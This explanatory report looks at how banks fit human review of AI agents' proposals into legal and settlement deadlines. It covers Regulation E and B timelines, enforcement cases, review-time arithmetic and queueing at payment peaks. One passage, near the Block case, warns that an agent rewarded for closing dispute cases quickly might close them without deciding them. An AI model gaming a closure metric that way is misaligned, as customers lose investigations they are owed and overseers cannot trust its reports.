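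Bank of America paid a $100 million penalty to the CFPB and, according to JD Supra, another $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB's order barred the bank from rejecting these cardholders' claims based solely on an automated fraud filter.

Block, which runs the payment app Cash App, missed deadlines mainly by failing to give customers provisional credit. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) reports at least 153,866 claims about unauthorised card transfers in which Block took more than ten business days to investigate and did not give the provisional credit it owed. Block's policy was never to give provisional credit for disputed transfers between individuals. It also failed to refund some customers within one business day of finding an error.

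Block's templates delayed other cases. Block used one to ask for information that Regulation E does not require before an investigation, such as whether the customer had contacted the merchant, and didn't complete the investigation if the customer failed to answer. It sent another in bulk to customers with old cases to ask whether their problem was still unresolved. Sending this message removed the case from Block's queue, although no one had worked on the case.

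An AI agent could write a more polite and personal version of either message, but the result would be the same. A bank that rewards an agent, or the team running it, for closing cases quickly should check how many of the closed cases contain a decision.

Some of Block's refusals relied on a single fact, for example that the payment came from a device the customer regularly used. A thief may have taken control of that device, so this doesn't prove that the customer authorised the payment. When an agent drafts a rejection, the reviewer should check whether it relies on a single fact like this. According to the CFPB, Block agreed to pay between $75 million and $120 million in redress and a $55 million penalty, also without admitting or denying the findings.

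According to the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association*, U.S. Bank froze unemployment benefit card accounts on suspicion of fraud and did not give eligible cardholders an adequate way to prove their identity and regain access in time. The bank's violations included breaches of the Regulation E provisions on written confirmation and the 45-day extension (the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2025). It agreed to pay $5.7 million in redress and a $15 million penalty (Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early*).

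None of these cases settles whether an AI agent could lawfully reject a claim with no person involved. Regulation E requires an investigation but does not require a human to carry it out. An agent that reads the account history and the customer's explanation does far more than a filter with three indicators. But a bank that relied on an agent's investigation would have to show that the agent had considered the evidence in each case, and a human reviewer's signed reasons are easier to defend than a model's log.

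### Enforcement since 2025

Federal enforcement has since weakened. The CFPB ended its order against U.S. Bank early, on 18 September 2025, after the bank had paid the penalty and the redress (Orrick, 2025). The OCC ended its own order against Bank of America in June 2026 (Hill, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, 2026). The CFPB also dropped its lawsuit against the operator of the payment network Zelle and three large banks over fraud on the network, less than three months after filing it (Protect Borrowers, *CFPB Pending Enforcement Actions Memo*, 2025).

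In May 2026, the CFPB replaced all its earlier enforcement priorities. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Update*, the new priorities include mortgages, credit reporting, debt collection and fraudulent fees, with a focus on fraud that has identifiable victims and measurable losses. Late answers to disputes are not a listed priority, though customers who lost money because a bank never investigated could still count as such victims. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the agency closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions (Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*). The FDIC, another federal bank supervisor, has announced that it will take enforcement action on consumer compliance only over repeated violations, according to ABA Banking Journal.

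The deadlines in Regulation E have not changed, and customers can sue under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Money Talks News reports that state attorneys general and banking agencies have stepped up enforcement and hired former CFPB staff. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, reports that bank examiners still find late or missing provisional credit and credits that omit interest. It would be unwise for a bank to treat the ten-business-day deadline as optional, because a review process built now will probably outlast current enforcement priorities.

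### Thirty days for a credit application

Suppose the Ohio bank has another agent that assesses personal loan applications. The agent reads the applicant's documents and credit report and drafts an approval, a refusal or a counteroffer (an offer of credit on different terms). An employee must approve each draft.

Regulation B requires a bank to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). If the bank receives the completed application on 2 March 2026, it must respond by Wednesday 1 April. These are calendar days, so the bank has only 22 working days after 2 March.

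| Situation | What starts the time | Notice due within | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed application | Receipt of the last information needed | 30 days | Complete on 2 March, due 1 April |
| Incomplete application | Receipt of the application | 30 days | Received on 2 March, due 1 April |
| Adverse action on an existing account | The action itself | 30 days | Taken on 20 March, due 19 April |
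| Counteroffer that the applicant doesn't accept | Notice of the counteroffer | 90 days | Sent on 1 April, due 30 June |

If an application lacks information that the applicant can supply, the bank can either decide on it anyway or send a written notice. The notice must list the missing information, set a reasonable time to provide it, and warn that the bank will otherwise not consider the application further. If the applicant then sends a missing payslip on 10 April, within the time allowed, the application is complete and the bank has until 10 May to answer. If an agent requests the information by phone and the applicant never responds, that request does not replace the written notice.

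Regulation B separately gives the bank 30 days to notify the applicant after refusing an incomplete application. The safer deadline is still 30 days after receiving the application, because the bank owes the applicant some answer by then.

Regulation B limits a bank's ability to delay a credit decision by having its agent request another document when human reviewers fall behind. If the bank already has enough information to decide and refuses the loan, it can't give an incomplete application as the reason. Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, the bank also has to collect the information it needs with reasonable diligence. For example, it should order the credit report promptly after the application arrives and promptly contact the applicant about anything missing.

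The reviewer has more time when the decision concerns an existing account. If the agent proposes on 2 March to cut a customer's card limit from $10,000 to $4,000, the 30 days start only when the bank makes the cut, so the reviewer can spend two weeks on the proposal without using any of that time.

A counteroffer can require two notices. The bank must send the offer within 30 days of the completed application and, if the applicant doesn't accept it, a notice of adverse action within 90 days of the offer (Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). The bank can instead combine the two in one letter at the start, so that the reviewer approves both at once and has no second deadline to meet.

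The same deadlines apply to business borrowers with annual revenue of up to $1 million. The bank must answer larger businesses within a reasonable time, and 30 days always counts as reasonable.

The CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The amendments concern discrimination and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and do not change these notice periods.

### Internal approval does not stop the time

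According to the summary in America's Credit Unions' *Inquiries, Applications & Regulation B*, an application is complete when the bank has received all the information it regularly obtains and considers for that type and amount of credit. For a mortgage, this may include a property valuation that takes weeks, while an application for a small personal loan may be complete within minutes, once the credit report arrives.

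The bank has 30 days to make and communicate its decision, including the time an employee takes to approve it. If the agent has all the documents on 2 March and the draft waits until 25 March for a reviewer, the notice is still due on 1 April.

A bank probably could not get around this by listing a reviewer's memo among the information it regularly considers. The commentary lets a lender choose its own information requirements, but the memo contains the bank's opinion of information it already has, and the duty of reasonable diligence would prevent the bank from waiting three weeks for its own employee to write it. The bank would also gain little by trying, since the review itself takes perhaps half an hour.

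The notice counts as given when the bank delivers or mails it, so the letter can arrive after 1 April. If the last mail leaves the building at 3:00 p.m. that day, an approval at 4:00 p.m. is too late.

### When the reviewer changes the reasons

A bank that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. "Internal policy" and "insufficient credit score" are not specific enough. The reasons must describe the factors that actually led to the decision, and this requirement can lengthen a review considerably.

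For example, the agent recommends refusing a loan and drafts a letter that gives the applicant's short employment as the reason. The reviewer thinks six months in a job is acceptable but refuses the loan because of unpaid debts in the credit report. The letter now gives the wrong reason, so the agent has to redraft it and someone has to check the new version. If the bank uses a credit score first and a person's judgement for borderline cases, the reasons for refusing a borderline case must come from both stages.

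If a review screen offers only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who agrees with a refusal would click "approve" and send the explanation even if it is false. The reviewer should confirm the decision and the reasons separately.

The bank can postpone the explanation by telling the applicant on 1 April that she has 60 days to ask for the reasons. It then has 30 days from her request to provide them. This gives it time to write a clear letter, but it must still decide by 1 April and keep a record of why.

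The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a notice when a bank refuses credit wholly or partly because of a credit report. The bank must disclose that it used the report. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if one is the number of recent credit enquiries. The Act sets no deadline in days for this notice, but the CFPB's sample forms combine it with the Regulation B notice, so banks usually send both within the 30 days.

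A bank that refuses a loan must state its reasons in the letter to the applicant, even if the letter also lists the factors behind the credit score. If the bank refused because of unpaid debts, for example, listing four factors from the credit bureau is not enough. An agent could easily merge the two lists because they look alike, and a hurried reviewer could easily miss the error.

### Cases that reach a reviewer on the last day

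A bank usually learns of a late high-value payment the same day, when Fedwire rejects the message or the customer calls to ask where the money is. But when a dispute passes its tenth business day, no outside system rejects it, and the customer may not know there was a deadline.

The bank's own screens can also obscure how little time is left for review. In the $1,800 dispute, suppose the agent asks the receiving bank about the payee on 3 March and gets a reply on Thursday 12 March. It finishes the draft on Friday at 4:30 p.m., and a reviewer opens it on Monday 16 March. The draft has waited less than one working day, but Monday is the last permitted day. If the agent has compared the wrong transfer, the bank can't repeat the investigation in time and has to pay the provisional credit that afternoon.

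The bank could tell the agent to submit whatever it has by the sixth business day, 10 March, and mark what is missing. The reviewer could then decide on the evidence available, or order the provisional credit on time and wait for the reply.

A bank can't gain time on a credit application by provisionally lending the money while it decides. If the reviewer finds a serious mistake on the afternoon of 1 April, the bank must either send the notice late or send one the reviewer believes is wrong. An early check therefore matters more for credit applications than for disputes, even though the bank has more time to decide on an application.

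Disputes and credit applications are especially likely to go unreviewed for days when the employees who review them also approve payments. A payment that must leave by 17:00 will seem more urgent than a dispute due in eight business days, and so will the next afternoon's payments. The bank can avoid this by reserving some reviewers, or a fixed part of each day, for disputes and credit applications.

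## How to calculate the time available for a human review

The time a reviewer has depends on which limits apply to the action, what work remains after approval, and when the agent's proposal arrives. A bank can calculate this time for each case in four steps.

1. List every limit on the action, from statute, the contract, the settlement system's timetable and the bank's own cut-offs.
2. Take the earliest.
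3. Subtract the time needed for the steps that follow approval. The result is the latest approval time.
4. Subtract the moment at which the proposal reaches the reviewer.

As a formula:

*T* = (*L* − *S*) − *P*

*L* is the earliest limit, *S* is the time needed for the steps after approval, and *P* is the moment the proposal reaches the reviewer. *T* is the time available for both waiting and review. If a reviewer needs time *R* to read the case and decide, the case can wait at most *W* = *T* − *R* before someone opens it. If *W* is negative, the review cannot finish in time even if a reviewer is free immediately.

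Some banks already apply step 2 to their customers' orders. Under Metro Bank's *Business Online Plus and Commercial Online Banking payment cut off times*, a payment that involves a currency conversion must meet the earlier of the two currencies' cut-offs.

### A Fedwire payment

Suppose a US bank has promised to send a customer's wire today, and the agent's proposal reaches the reviewer at 5:20 p.m. Eastern Time. The durations below are illustrative.

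| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Fedwire's cut-off for customer payments | 6:45 p.m. |
| *S* | Screening (10 minutes), release and transmission (15), repair of a rejected message (20) | 45 minutes |
| *L* − *S* | Latest approval time | 6:00 p.m. |
| *P* | Proposal reaches the reviewer | 5:20 p.m. |
| *T* | Time available | 40 minutes |
| *R* | Reading and deciding | 6 minutes |
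| *W* | Longest possible wait | 34 minutes |

A reviewer has to open the case by 5:54 p.m. A reviewer who opens it at 5:58 and takes the usual six minutes will approve it at 6:04, and the payment will be on time only if a later step is faster than planned.

Most payments will not need the 20 minutes for repair. But if the bank does not reserve that time and approves a payment at 6:20 p.m., it has no time to correct and resend a message that Fedwire rejects. If the repair changes the payee or the amount, a reviewer also has to approve the payment again within those 20 minutes.

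When limits apply to different stages of the payment, the bank should adjust the four steps by subtracting from each limit only the time needed between approval and that limit, then using the earliest result. Suppose this bank also stops releasing wires at 6:20 p.m. Only screening comes between approval and release, so the release cut-off allows approval until 6:10. Fedwire's cut-off allows approval only until 6:00, so the reviewer must finish by then. If the bank subtracted all 45 minutes from 6:20 because it is the earliest limit, it would get 5:35 and lose 25 minutes of review time.

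### A same-day promise over CHAPS

The British manufacturer's £400,000 order arrives at 14:10 on Tuesday, and the agent's proposal reaches the reviewer at 14:30. The law gives the bank until the end of Wednesday, but the bank has promised same-day payment for this order. It stops releasing CHAPS payments at 17:00 and allows 25 minutes for screening, 15 for release and transmission, and 20 for repair.

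| Limit | Steps to subtract | Latest approval time |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's release cut-off, 17:00 | Screening, 25 minutes | Tuesday 16:35 |
| Tuesday's CHAPS cut-off, 17:40 | All three steps, 60 minutes | Tuesday 16:40 |
| Wednesday's release cut-off, 17:00 (if only the statute applied) | Screening, 25 minutes | Wednesday 16:35 |

Because of the promise, the reviewer has 2 hours and 5 minutes. Without it, the deadline would be 26 hours and 5 minutes away, but only 10 hours and 5 minutes of that would be working time if reviewers work from 9:00 to 17:00. The bank's software should count only the hours when a reviewer is at work.

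A late cut-off for customers can make a blocking review impossible. Coutts' *What are the payment cut-off times?* gives 17:30 as the British private bank's cut-off for CHAPS, ten minutes before the system stops taking customer payments at 17:40. If a bank promised same-day payment for every order it received by 17:30, and needed the 60 minutes above after each approval, it would have to approve each order by 16:40. An order that arrived at 17:29 would already be 49 minutes too late.

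### How long reviewers take

The six minutes for reading are an assumption, and there is little published evidence to replace it. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, timed three professional fraud analysts as they checked card purchases from an online retailer. They averaged 79 seconds per case with the transaction data alone, and 51 seconds when they also saw a fraud score from a machine-learning model.

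Those averages include ten minutes for each case an analyst escalated to a senior colleague, an estimate based on conversations with the analysts. They escalated 5.9% of cases without the score and 2.2% with it. Excluding the ten minutes, the averages would be about 44 and 38 seconds, so most of the time saved came from fewer escalations rather than faster reading.

The purchases dated from 2019. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than live work because it had fewer transactions to review in the time allotted. Checking a £400,000 payment against an e-mail and an invoice probably takes longer than 44 seconds.

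Other figures are weaker or cover different work. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant payment system, assumes a median of six minutes per case and states that this figure has no public source. Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020) reports that the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau estimates about 20 minutes to review a case of suspicious activity and 25 minutes to document a decision not to report it. Those reviews decide whether to file a report, not whether to release a payment. Sayari's *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026) estimates that investigating one false alert takes roughly 30 minutes, but the company sells alert-handling products and benefits from a high figure.

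None of these sources measures how long an employee takes to approve a payment that an agent has prepared. A bank could start with an estimate of six minutes, but it should soon replace that with its own reviewers' times, including those from the busy end of the day.

### When screening finds a possible match

The ten minutes for screening in the Fedwire case are enough only if the software finds nothing or an analyst can clear the alert almost at once. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, the FCA found that 47% of firms resolved payment-screening alerts within one working day on average, and that around 20% took three to five days. Even an alert resolved in less than a working day can easily make a same-day payment late. These firm-wide averages presumably include the time an alert waits for an analyst, so they do not measure how long the analysis itself takes.

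Part of the delay comes from passing the alert between people. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) explains that a first analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the entry on the sanctions list, and sends any case they can't clear to an investigator. Banks that use the screening service of Swift, the network for payment messages between banks, can also require a second person to confirm the decision on an alert. A payment can therefore wait for two or three more people after the reviewer has approved it. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) also attributes alert backlogs to delays in updating sanctions lists.

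A language model might shorten the wait by doing the first analyst's job, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Huyut tested three models on alerts about 12,200 invented customers. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule based mainly on dates of birth. But they also cleared 1.6 to 2.2% of the customers who were on a sanctions list and had triggered an alert. The rule cleared none of them, once Huyut excluded 21 customers with faulty test data. He concludes that banks could use such models only behind a fixed date check, and only if every doubt about a name still goes to an investigator.

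### Choices that change the result

If the bank screens the wire against the sanctions list while it waits for a reviewer, the latest approval time in the Fedwire case moves from 6:00 to 6:10 p.m. This helps more when screening finds a possible match, because an analyst can start reviewing the match at 5:20 instead of after approval. But the bank has to screen the payment again if the reviewer corrects the payee's name or the list changes before release.

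The FCA describes a retail bank that missed such a change. The bank had screened a payment, but it came back shortly after the UK sanctioned the original sender. The bank did not screen the returned payment against the updated list, so it sent the money back to the sender when it should have frozen it. A bank that screens early should therefore leave a minute or two after approval for an automated check against the latest list.

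An agent that submits its proposal ten minutes earlier gives the reviewer ten more minutes. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that reviews business accounts for signs of compromise and takes 175 seconds on average. It spends most of this time calling other systems one after another, so running the calls in parallel would save more time than switching to a faster language model. An agent that prepares payments may well have the same bottleneck, because it also must look up customers, accounts and earlier payments.

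The content of the proposal affects the reading time. When Amarasinghe and colleagues added explanations of the fraud score, the average time per case rose from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67, and the analysts' decisions did not improve. The explanations listed the six factors that most influenced the score, so the result may not apply to an agent's written reasons. Still, a bank should test whether showing reviewers those reasons improves their decisions before it sets aside time for reading them.

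The review screen should show the latest approval time for each case. In the Fedwire case this is 6:00 p.m., and a reviewer who sees only the 6:45 cut-off will think they have 45 minutes more than they do. The software also has to recalculate this time when a reviewer makes a correction. At Standard Bank, where larger amounts have earlier cut-offs, correcting a sterling payment from 4.9 million to 5.1 million would move the cut-off from 15:00 to 12:30, which may already have passed.

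If the bank requires a second approver, the 40 minutes in the Fedwire example have to cover two readings of six minutes each, which leaves 28 minutes for waiting. If the case waits 20 minutes for the first reviewer, the second has to open it within eight minutes of the first approval. The two could instead review the case at the same time, each starting as late as 5:54 p.m., but if either corrects the payment, the other has to look at it again.

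Customers with two approvers of their own have the same problem. At CAF Bank, which serves charities, a Faster Payment must be fully authorised by the 4:30 p.m. cut-off. A payment that still lacks an approval then typically leaves the account on the next working day. The bank also asks customers to allow two hours for security checks after authorisation, which is longer than the 45 minutes in the Fedwire case.

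### Common errors

The most tempting error is to plan with average times, because many reviews take longer. If review times follow the distribution that Zeimarani and colleagues assume, the median is 6 minutes and the mean about 7.2, but one review in twenty takes more than 16 minutes. A reviewer who opened each case with 7.2 minutes left would run out of time in about 38% of them. To allow for a 16-minute review in the Fedwire case, the bank has to limit the wait to 24 minutes instead of 34.

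Averages are just as unreliable for the steps after approval. A bank that promises money will reach a payee abroad by a certain time has to allow for processing at the payee's bank. FST Media's *‘Beneficiary banks’ a major choke point in cross-border payments process* reports an average processing time of 8 hours and 36 minutes for international payments, but a median of 1 hour and 38 minutes. Neither figure suits every country, so the bank needs times for the route it is using. According to BIS's *SWIFT gpi data indicate drivers of fast cross-border payments* (2022), the median is under five minutes on the quickest routes but over two days on some others. More recent data in Swift's *Unlocking last mile speed in cross-border payments* (2026) attribute around 80% of the total time to the stage after the payment reaches the payee's bank, when the sending bank cannot speed it up.

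A bank can also be too cautious if it adds up the slowest plausible time for every step. If three independent steps each have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding their allowance, all three will do so in only 1 case in 8,000. It is better to measure the whole period from approval to acceptance by Fedwire and subtract the time within which 99% of payments complete it. This does not cover breakdowns, such as the outage of an external screening system that left thousands of payments queuing at one retail bank in the FCA's review.

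Another error is to count from the agent's output when the time limit runs from the customer's order. If a contract requires release within two hours of the order, an order that arrives at 14:10 must be released by 16:10. If the agent finishes at 14:50 and the software counts from then, it will show a deadline of 16:50. The error grows with the time the agent takes, and the cases that take longest may also be the hardest to review.

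Misreading the time zone of a cut-off can make a company's deadline too early or too late. Lead Bank's cut-off for same-day wires is 4:00 p.m. Central Time. A company in New York that read this as Eastern Time would stop an hour early, while one in Denver that read it as Mountain Time would be an hour late. The label "GMT" is ambiguous in summer, when 15:00 GMT is 16:00 on a London clock. Coutts labels its cut-offs "GMT/BST", which makes clear that they follow the London clock all year, but Standard Bank's list has only "GMT". If Standard Bank means London time, a customer who takes the label literally will be an hour late from spring to autumn.

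Clock changes can shift the local deadline for reviewers in another country. For most of the year, a latest approval time of 6:00 p.m. in New York is 23:00 in London. From 14 to 28 March 2027 it will be 22:00, because American clocks go forward two weeks before British ones. A London reviewer who approved a wire at 23:00 during those weeks would miss Fedwire's customer cut-off by 15 minutes. The bank should store each limit in the time zone of the system that sets it, and convert it to the reviewer's local time for each date.

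Holidays also differ between countries. Monday 3 May 2027 is a bank holiday in England but an ordinary business day for Fedwire, so a bank whose London staff review American wires needs reviewers at work that day. Once the Federal Reserve Banks open Fedwire on Sundays and weekday holidays, the software will also need a record of whether the bank itself sends payments on those days.

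## How review queues lead to missed settlement at busy times

In the Fedwire example, a reviewer has to open the payment within 34 minutes of receiving the agent's proposal. The wait depends on how many other cases are in the queue and how fast the team works through them. A bank needs four figures to predict whether a reviewer will open the payment in time.

- The arrival rate is the number of cases that reach the reviewers in an hour.
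- The review rate is the number of cases one reviewer can finish in an hour. At six minutes a case, it is ten.
- Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the number of cases the whole team can finish in an hour. Eight reviewers can finish 80, so 60 arrivals an hour give a utilisation of 75%.
- The backlog is the number of cases waiting for a reviewer at a given moment.

As utilisation approaches 100%, waits grow much faster than the number of cases. At 75%, the bank pays for idle time equal to two of its eight reviewers. A manager may want to cut that idle time, but doing so would lengthen waits.

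### Why waits rise steeply near full capacity

Eight reviewers who average six minutes a case can finish 80 cases an hour. Even if they receive only 76, some cases will wait, because payments arrive in clusters and some reviews take longer than others. Suppose ten more cases than usual arrive within a few minutes. A team that normally receives 60 cases an hour can finish 20 more than that, so it clears the extra ten in half an hour. A team that normally receives 76 can finish only four more an hour, so it needs two and a half hours, and another cluster will probably arrive before then.

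The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, gives the average wait. Take *c* reviewers who each finish μ cases an hour, and λ arrivals an hour. Then *a* = λ/μ is the number of reviewers the work keeps busy on average, and ρ = *a*/*c* is the utilisation. The chance that a new case has to wait is

*C* = *Q* / (*K* + *Q*)

where *Q* = *a*ᶜ / (*c*! × (1 − ρ)) and *K* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

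The mean wait in hours, counting the cases that do not wait at all, is

*C* / (*c*μ − λ)

With eight reviewers and 60 arrivals an hour, *a* is 6 and ρ is 0.75. *Q* is about 166.6 and *K* is about 300.1, so *C* is 0.36. Dividing *C* by the spare capacity of 20 cases an hour gives an average wait of 0.018 hours, or about 1.1 minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait | Share waiting over 34 minutes |
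|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 6% | 5 seconds | Practically none |
| 60 | 75% | 36% | 1.1 minutes | Practically none |
| 72 | 90% | 70% | 5.3 minutes | 0.8% |
| 76 | 95% | 84% | 12.7 minutes | 9% |
| 78 | 97.5% | 92% | 27.6 minutes | 30% |

Going from 60 to 76 arrivals an hour adds 27% more work and makes the mean wait about twelve times as long. Two more arrivals an hour then more than double the mean wait. The last column comes from *C* × e^(−(*c*μ − λ)*t*), the chance of waiting longer than *t* hours when reviewers take cases in order of arrival. With a mean wait of 12.7 minutes, about one payment in eleven would still wait longer than the 34 minutes available.

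If the bank splits the eight reviewers into two groups of four, each with its own 38 cases an hour, the mean wait rises from 12.7 to 26.7 minutes, even though utilisation is still 95%. The wait grows because reviewers in one group are sometimes idle while cases wait for the other. A bank that wants specialists for tax payments or property purchases can reduce this delay by letting them take ordinary cases when their own queue is empty.

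### What the formula assumes

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that all reviewers are equally fast, and that every case stays in the queue until it is reviewed. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and a few are very long. Actual review times probably vary less, which would shorten the waits. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean wait at 76 arrivals would be about half as long.

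An error in the average review time is more serious. If the six minutes is a median and the mean is 7.2 minutes, as in the distribution that Zeimarani and colleagues assume, eight reviewers can finish only about 67 cases an hour. The 76 arrivals an hour then exceed their capacity, and the queue grows for as long as cases arrive at that rate. A bank must therefore calculate capacity from the mean, even though the median better describes a typical case.

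The formula also applies only to a queue that has run long enough to settle at its long-run average. At 95% utilisation, a queue that is empty at 9:00 a.m. takes most of the working day to get close to that average, so 12.7 minutes is too high for the morning.

Erlang C cannot be used for a short peak above capacity. If 120 cases an hour reach a team that can finish 80, *c*μ − λ is negative and no stable average exists. But the peak may last only two hours, and the bank has to count the backlog period by period to find how many payments will still be waiting at the latest approval time.

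### A two-hour peak above capacity

For each period, the calculation is

backlog at the end = backlog at the start + arrivals − cases the team can review

with zero as the minimum. Suppose the same eight reviewers work from 9:00 a.m. to 6:00 p.m., which is the latest approval time for every payment. The arrival figures are invented.

| Period | Arrivals per hour | Total arrivals | Cases the team can review | Backlog at the end |
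|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m.–1:00 p.m. | 30 | 120 | 320 | 0 |
| 1:00–3:00 p.m. | 60 | 120 | 160 | 0 |
| 3:00–5:00 p.m. | 120 | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| 5:00–6:00 p.m. | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Of the day's 520 payments, 40 miss the cut-off, although the team could have reviewed 720. Average utilisation is only 72%, so in a monthly report the bank would appear to have more reviewers than it needs. Nearly all the spare capacity is before 3:00 p.m., and reviewers cannot use it to check payments that customers have not yet ordered.

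If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, every payment that arrives by 5:00 p.m. is approved in time and all 40 that arrive later miss the cut-off. At 5:00 p.m. the queue is an hour long and the cut-off is an hour away, so a payment that arrives then is approved just in time. Customers ordered the late payments after the rush had ended. Taking cases in a different order would change which payments are late, but not how many.

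A manager can forecast the problem at 3:00 p.m., when the queue is still empty. The bank expects 280 more payments by 6:00 p.m., but eight reviewers can finish only 240 in that time. A screen that shows only the current backlog would give no warning until the queue began to grow. At 4:00 p.m. it would show a 30-minute wait, which is still within the limit.

Small changes to the figures have large effects.

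| Change | Cases reviewed per hour | Backlog at 5:00 p.m. | Late at 6:00 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Nine reviewers | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Ten reviewers | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Reviews take 7.5 minutes instead of 6 | 64 | 112 | 88 |
| Half as many payments go to review | 80 | 0 | 0 |

When each review takes 25% longer, the number of late payments more than doubles. Halving the share of payments that need review removes the backlog, because even the busiest hours then bring only 60 cases.

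Five reviewers until 1:00 p.m., eight until 3:00 and ten until 6:00 would leave no backlog, just as ten all day would. This schedule would use 66 reviewer-hours instead of the present 72, but people may not accept three-hour afternoon shifts.

This calculation is slightly optimistic because it treats payments as a smooth flow. About four payments arrive after 5:54 p.m., too late for a six-minute review however many reviewers are free. Ten reviewers can also handle only 20 extra cases between 3:00 and 6:00 p.m. If arrivals and review times vary as randomly as Erlang C assumes, that margin will run out on roughly one day in five. A bank that wants to miss the cut-off only a few times a year needs more spare review capacity than a calculation based on averages would show.

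### When payments concentrate

The invented peak at 3:00 p.m. resembles the real one on Fedwire. *The Dueling Intraday Demands on Reserves* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), an analysis by New York Fed staff, found that between April and June 2024 the busiest 90 minutes by value ran from 3:00 to 4:30 p.m. Eastern Time. Banks settled more than half of the day's value after about 11:40 a.m., in the last third of Fedwire's 22-hour day.

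Banks partly cause this peak. A bank with little money in its Federal Reserve account often delays its payments until others have paid it. *The timing and funding of Fedwire funds transfers* describes how the peak then reinforces itself. Banks send payments when many others do, because that is when they can most easily fund them with incoming money.

The peak has moved over the years. McAndrews and Kroeger document that Fedwire payments shifted hours earlier after the 2008 financial crisis. Between 2015 and 2019, the time by which half of the day's value had settled moved almost an hour later while the total that banks held at the Federal Reserve fell, according to Liberty Street Economics. It moved earlier again when those holdings grew from 2019 to 2022.

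A bank should be careful about using these figures to plan review shifts. They measure the value of payments, most of which comes from a small number of very large ones, while reviewers' workload depends on the number of payments. They also record when payments settled, not when they were reviewed. A payment that settled at 4:00 p.m. may have been approved at 11:00 a.m. and then waited for the treasury department to release it. The times when the bank's own agent submitted its proposals are a better guide.

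T2, the euro area's system, has a flatter settlement pattern. Banks can submit payments up to ten days ahead, and most of these settle as soon as processing opens at 02:30. T2 has settled 30.6% of the day's payments by 08:00 and 99.7% by the customer cut-off at 17:00, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. Reviewers probably approve the 02:30 payments on the previous day, so a German bank's review queue could still peak in the afternoon.

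Differences between days are easier to plan for. CHAPS handled 207,609 payments on an average day in 2024. It handled 342,604 on 28 March, the Thursday before Easter, and a record 344,099 on 2 April, the first working day after the holiday, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*. These dates were also the last working day of one month and the first of the next, so the higher volumes may be due to the holiday, the month-end or both.

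T2 settled almost 700,000 payments on 30 June 2025, about 60% more than the daily average and the most of any day that year. Its busiest day by value was 30 April, the last day of the month and the eve of the May Day holiday. Turnover that day was €2.9 trillion, compared with an average of €1.9 trillion.

If volume at the bank in the example rose by 66%, as it did across CHAPS on 2 April 2024, about 260 of some 860 payments would miss the cut-off. Average utilisation on an ordinary day is 72%, so the higher volume would exceed the reviewers' capacity for the whole day by about 140 payments. More than 140 would miss the cut-off because the reviewers would still have spare time in the morning that they could not use later. The bank would need 17 reviewers from 3:00 p.m., more than twice the normal team, to clear every payment in time.

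Banks can use the calendar to predict these busy days months ahead. Tom Davies wrote in April 2025, in a post reproduced on mjd.id.au's *RTGS* page, that forecasts of CHAPS volumes help participants decide on staffing. A bank can use a system-wide forecast to decide which days need more reviewers, but it needs its own records to decide which hours need them.

### What late payments did to customers

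Two recent disruptions are good evidence of what happens when many payments are late. Both were system failures, not review backlogs, so they don't indicate how often human review delays payments.

On 18 July 2024, a problem at Swift delayed CHAPS payments, as Central Banking's *BoE's high-value payment system hit by 'global payments issue'* reported. The Bank of England's *CHAPS payments issue* (2024) said the delays affected high-value and time-sensitive payments, including some house purchases. Swift restored the service that day, and the Bank expected every payment it had received to settle by the end of the day, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England*.

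The settlement statistics for such a day would look almost normal, even though a house buyer with a 14:00 contractual deadline could have completed late.

T2 failed for longer on 27 February 2025, when a storage component and its backup broke down together. It was unavailable for about ten hours, according to the ECB, and T2S, the platform that settles securities trades, was down for about eight. A spokesperson for Germany's central bank said transfers including wages, pensions and welfare payments could take several hours longer than usual, Daily Sabah reported.

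Yet T2 rejected few payments. It normally rejects whatever is still unsettled at the cut-off, and in February 2025 it rejected an average of 74 payments a day, compared with four in August. That is roughly 1,500 for the whole of February, in a system that handles more than 400,000 payments a day. Presumably the main reason is that the ECB kept T2 open until about midnight, so banks could still send the payments that had been waiting.

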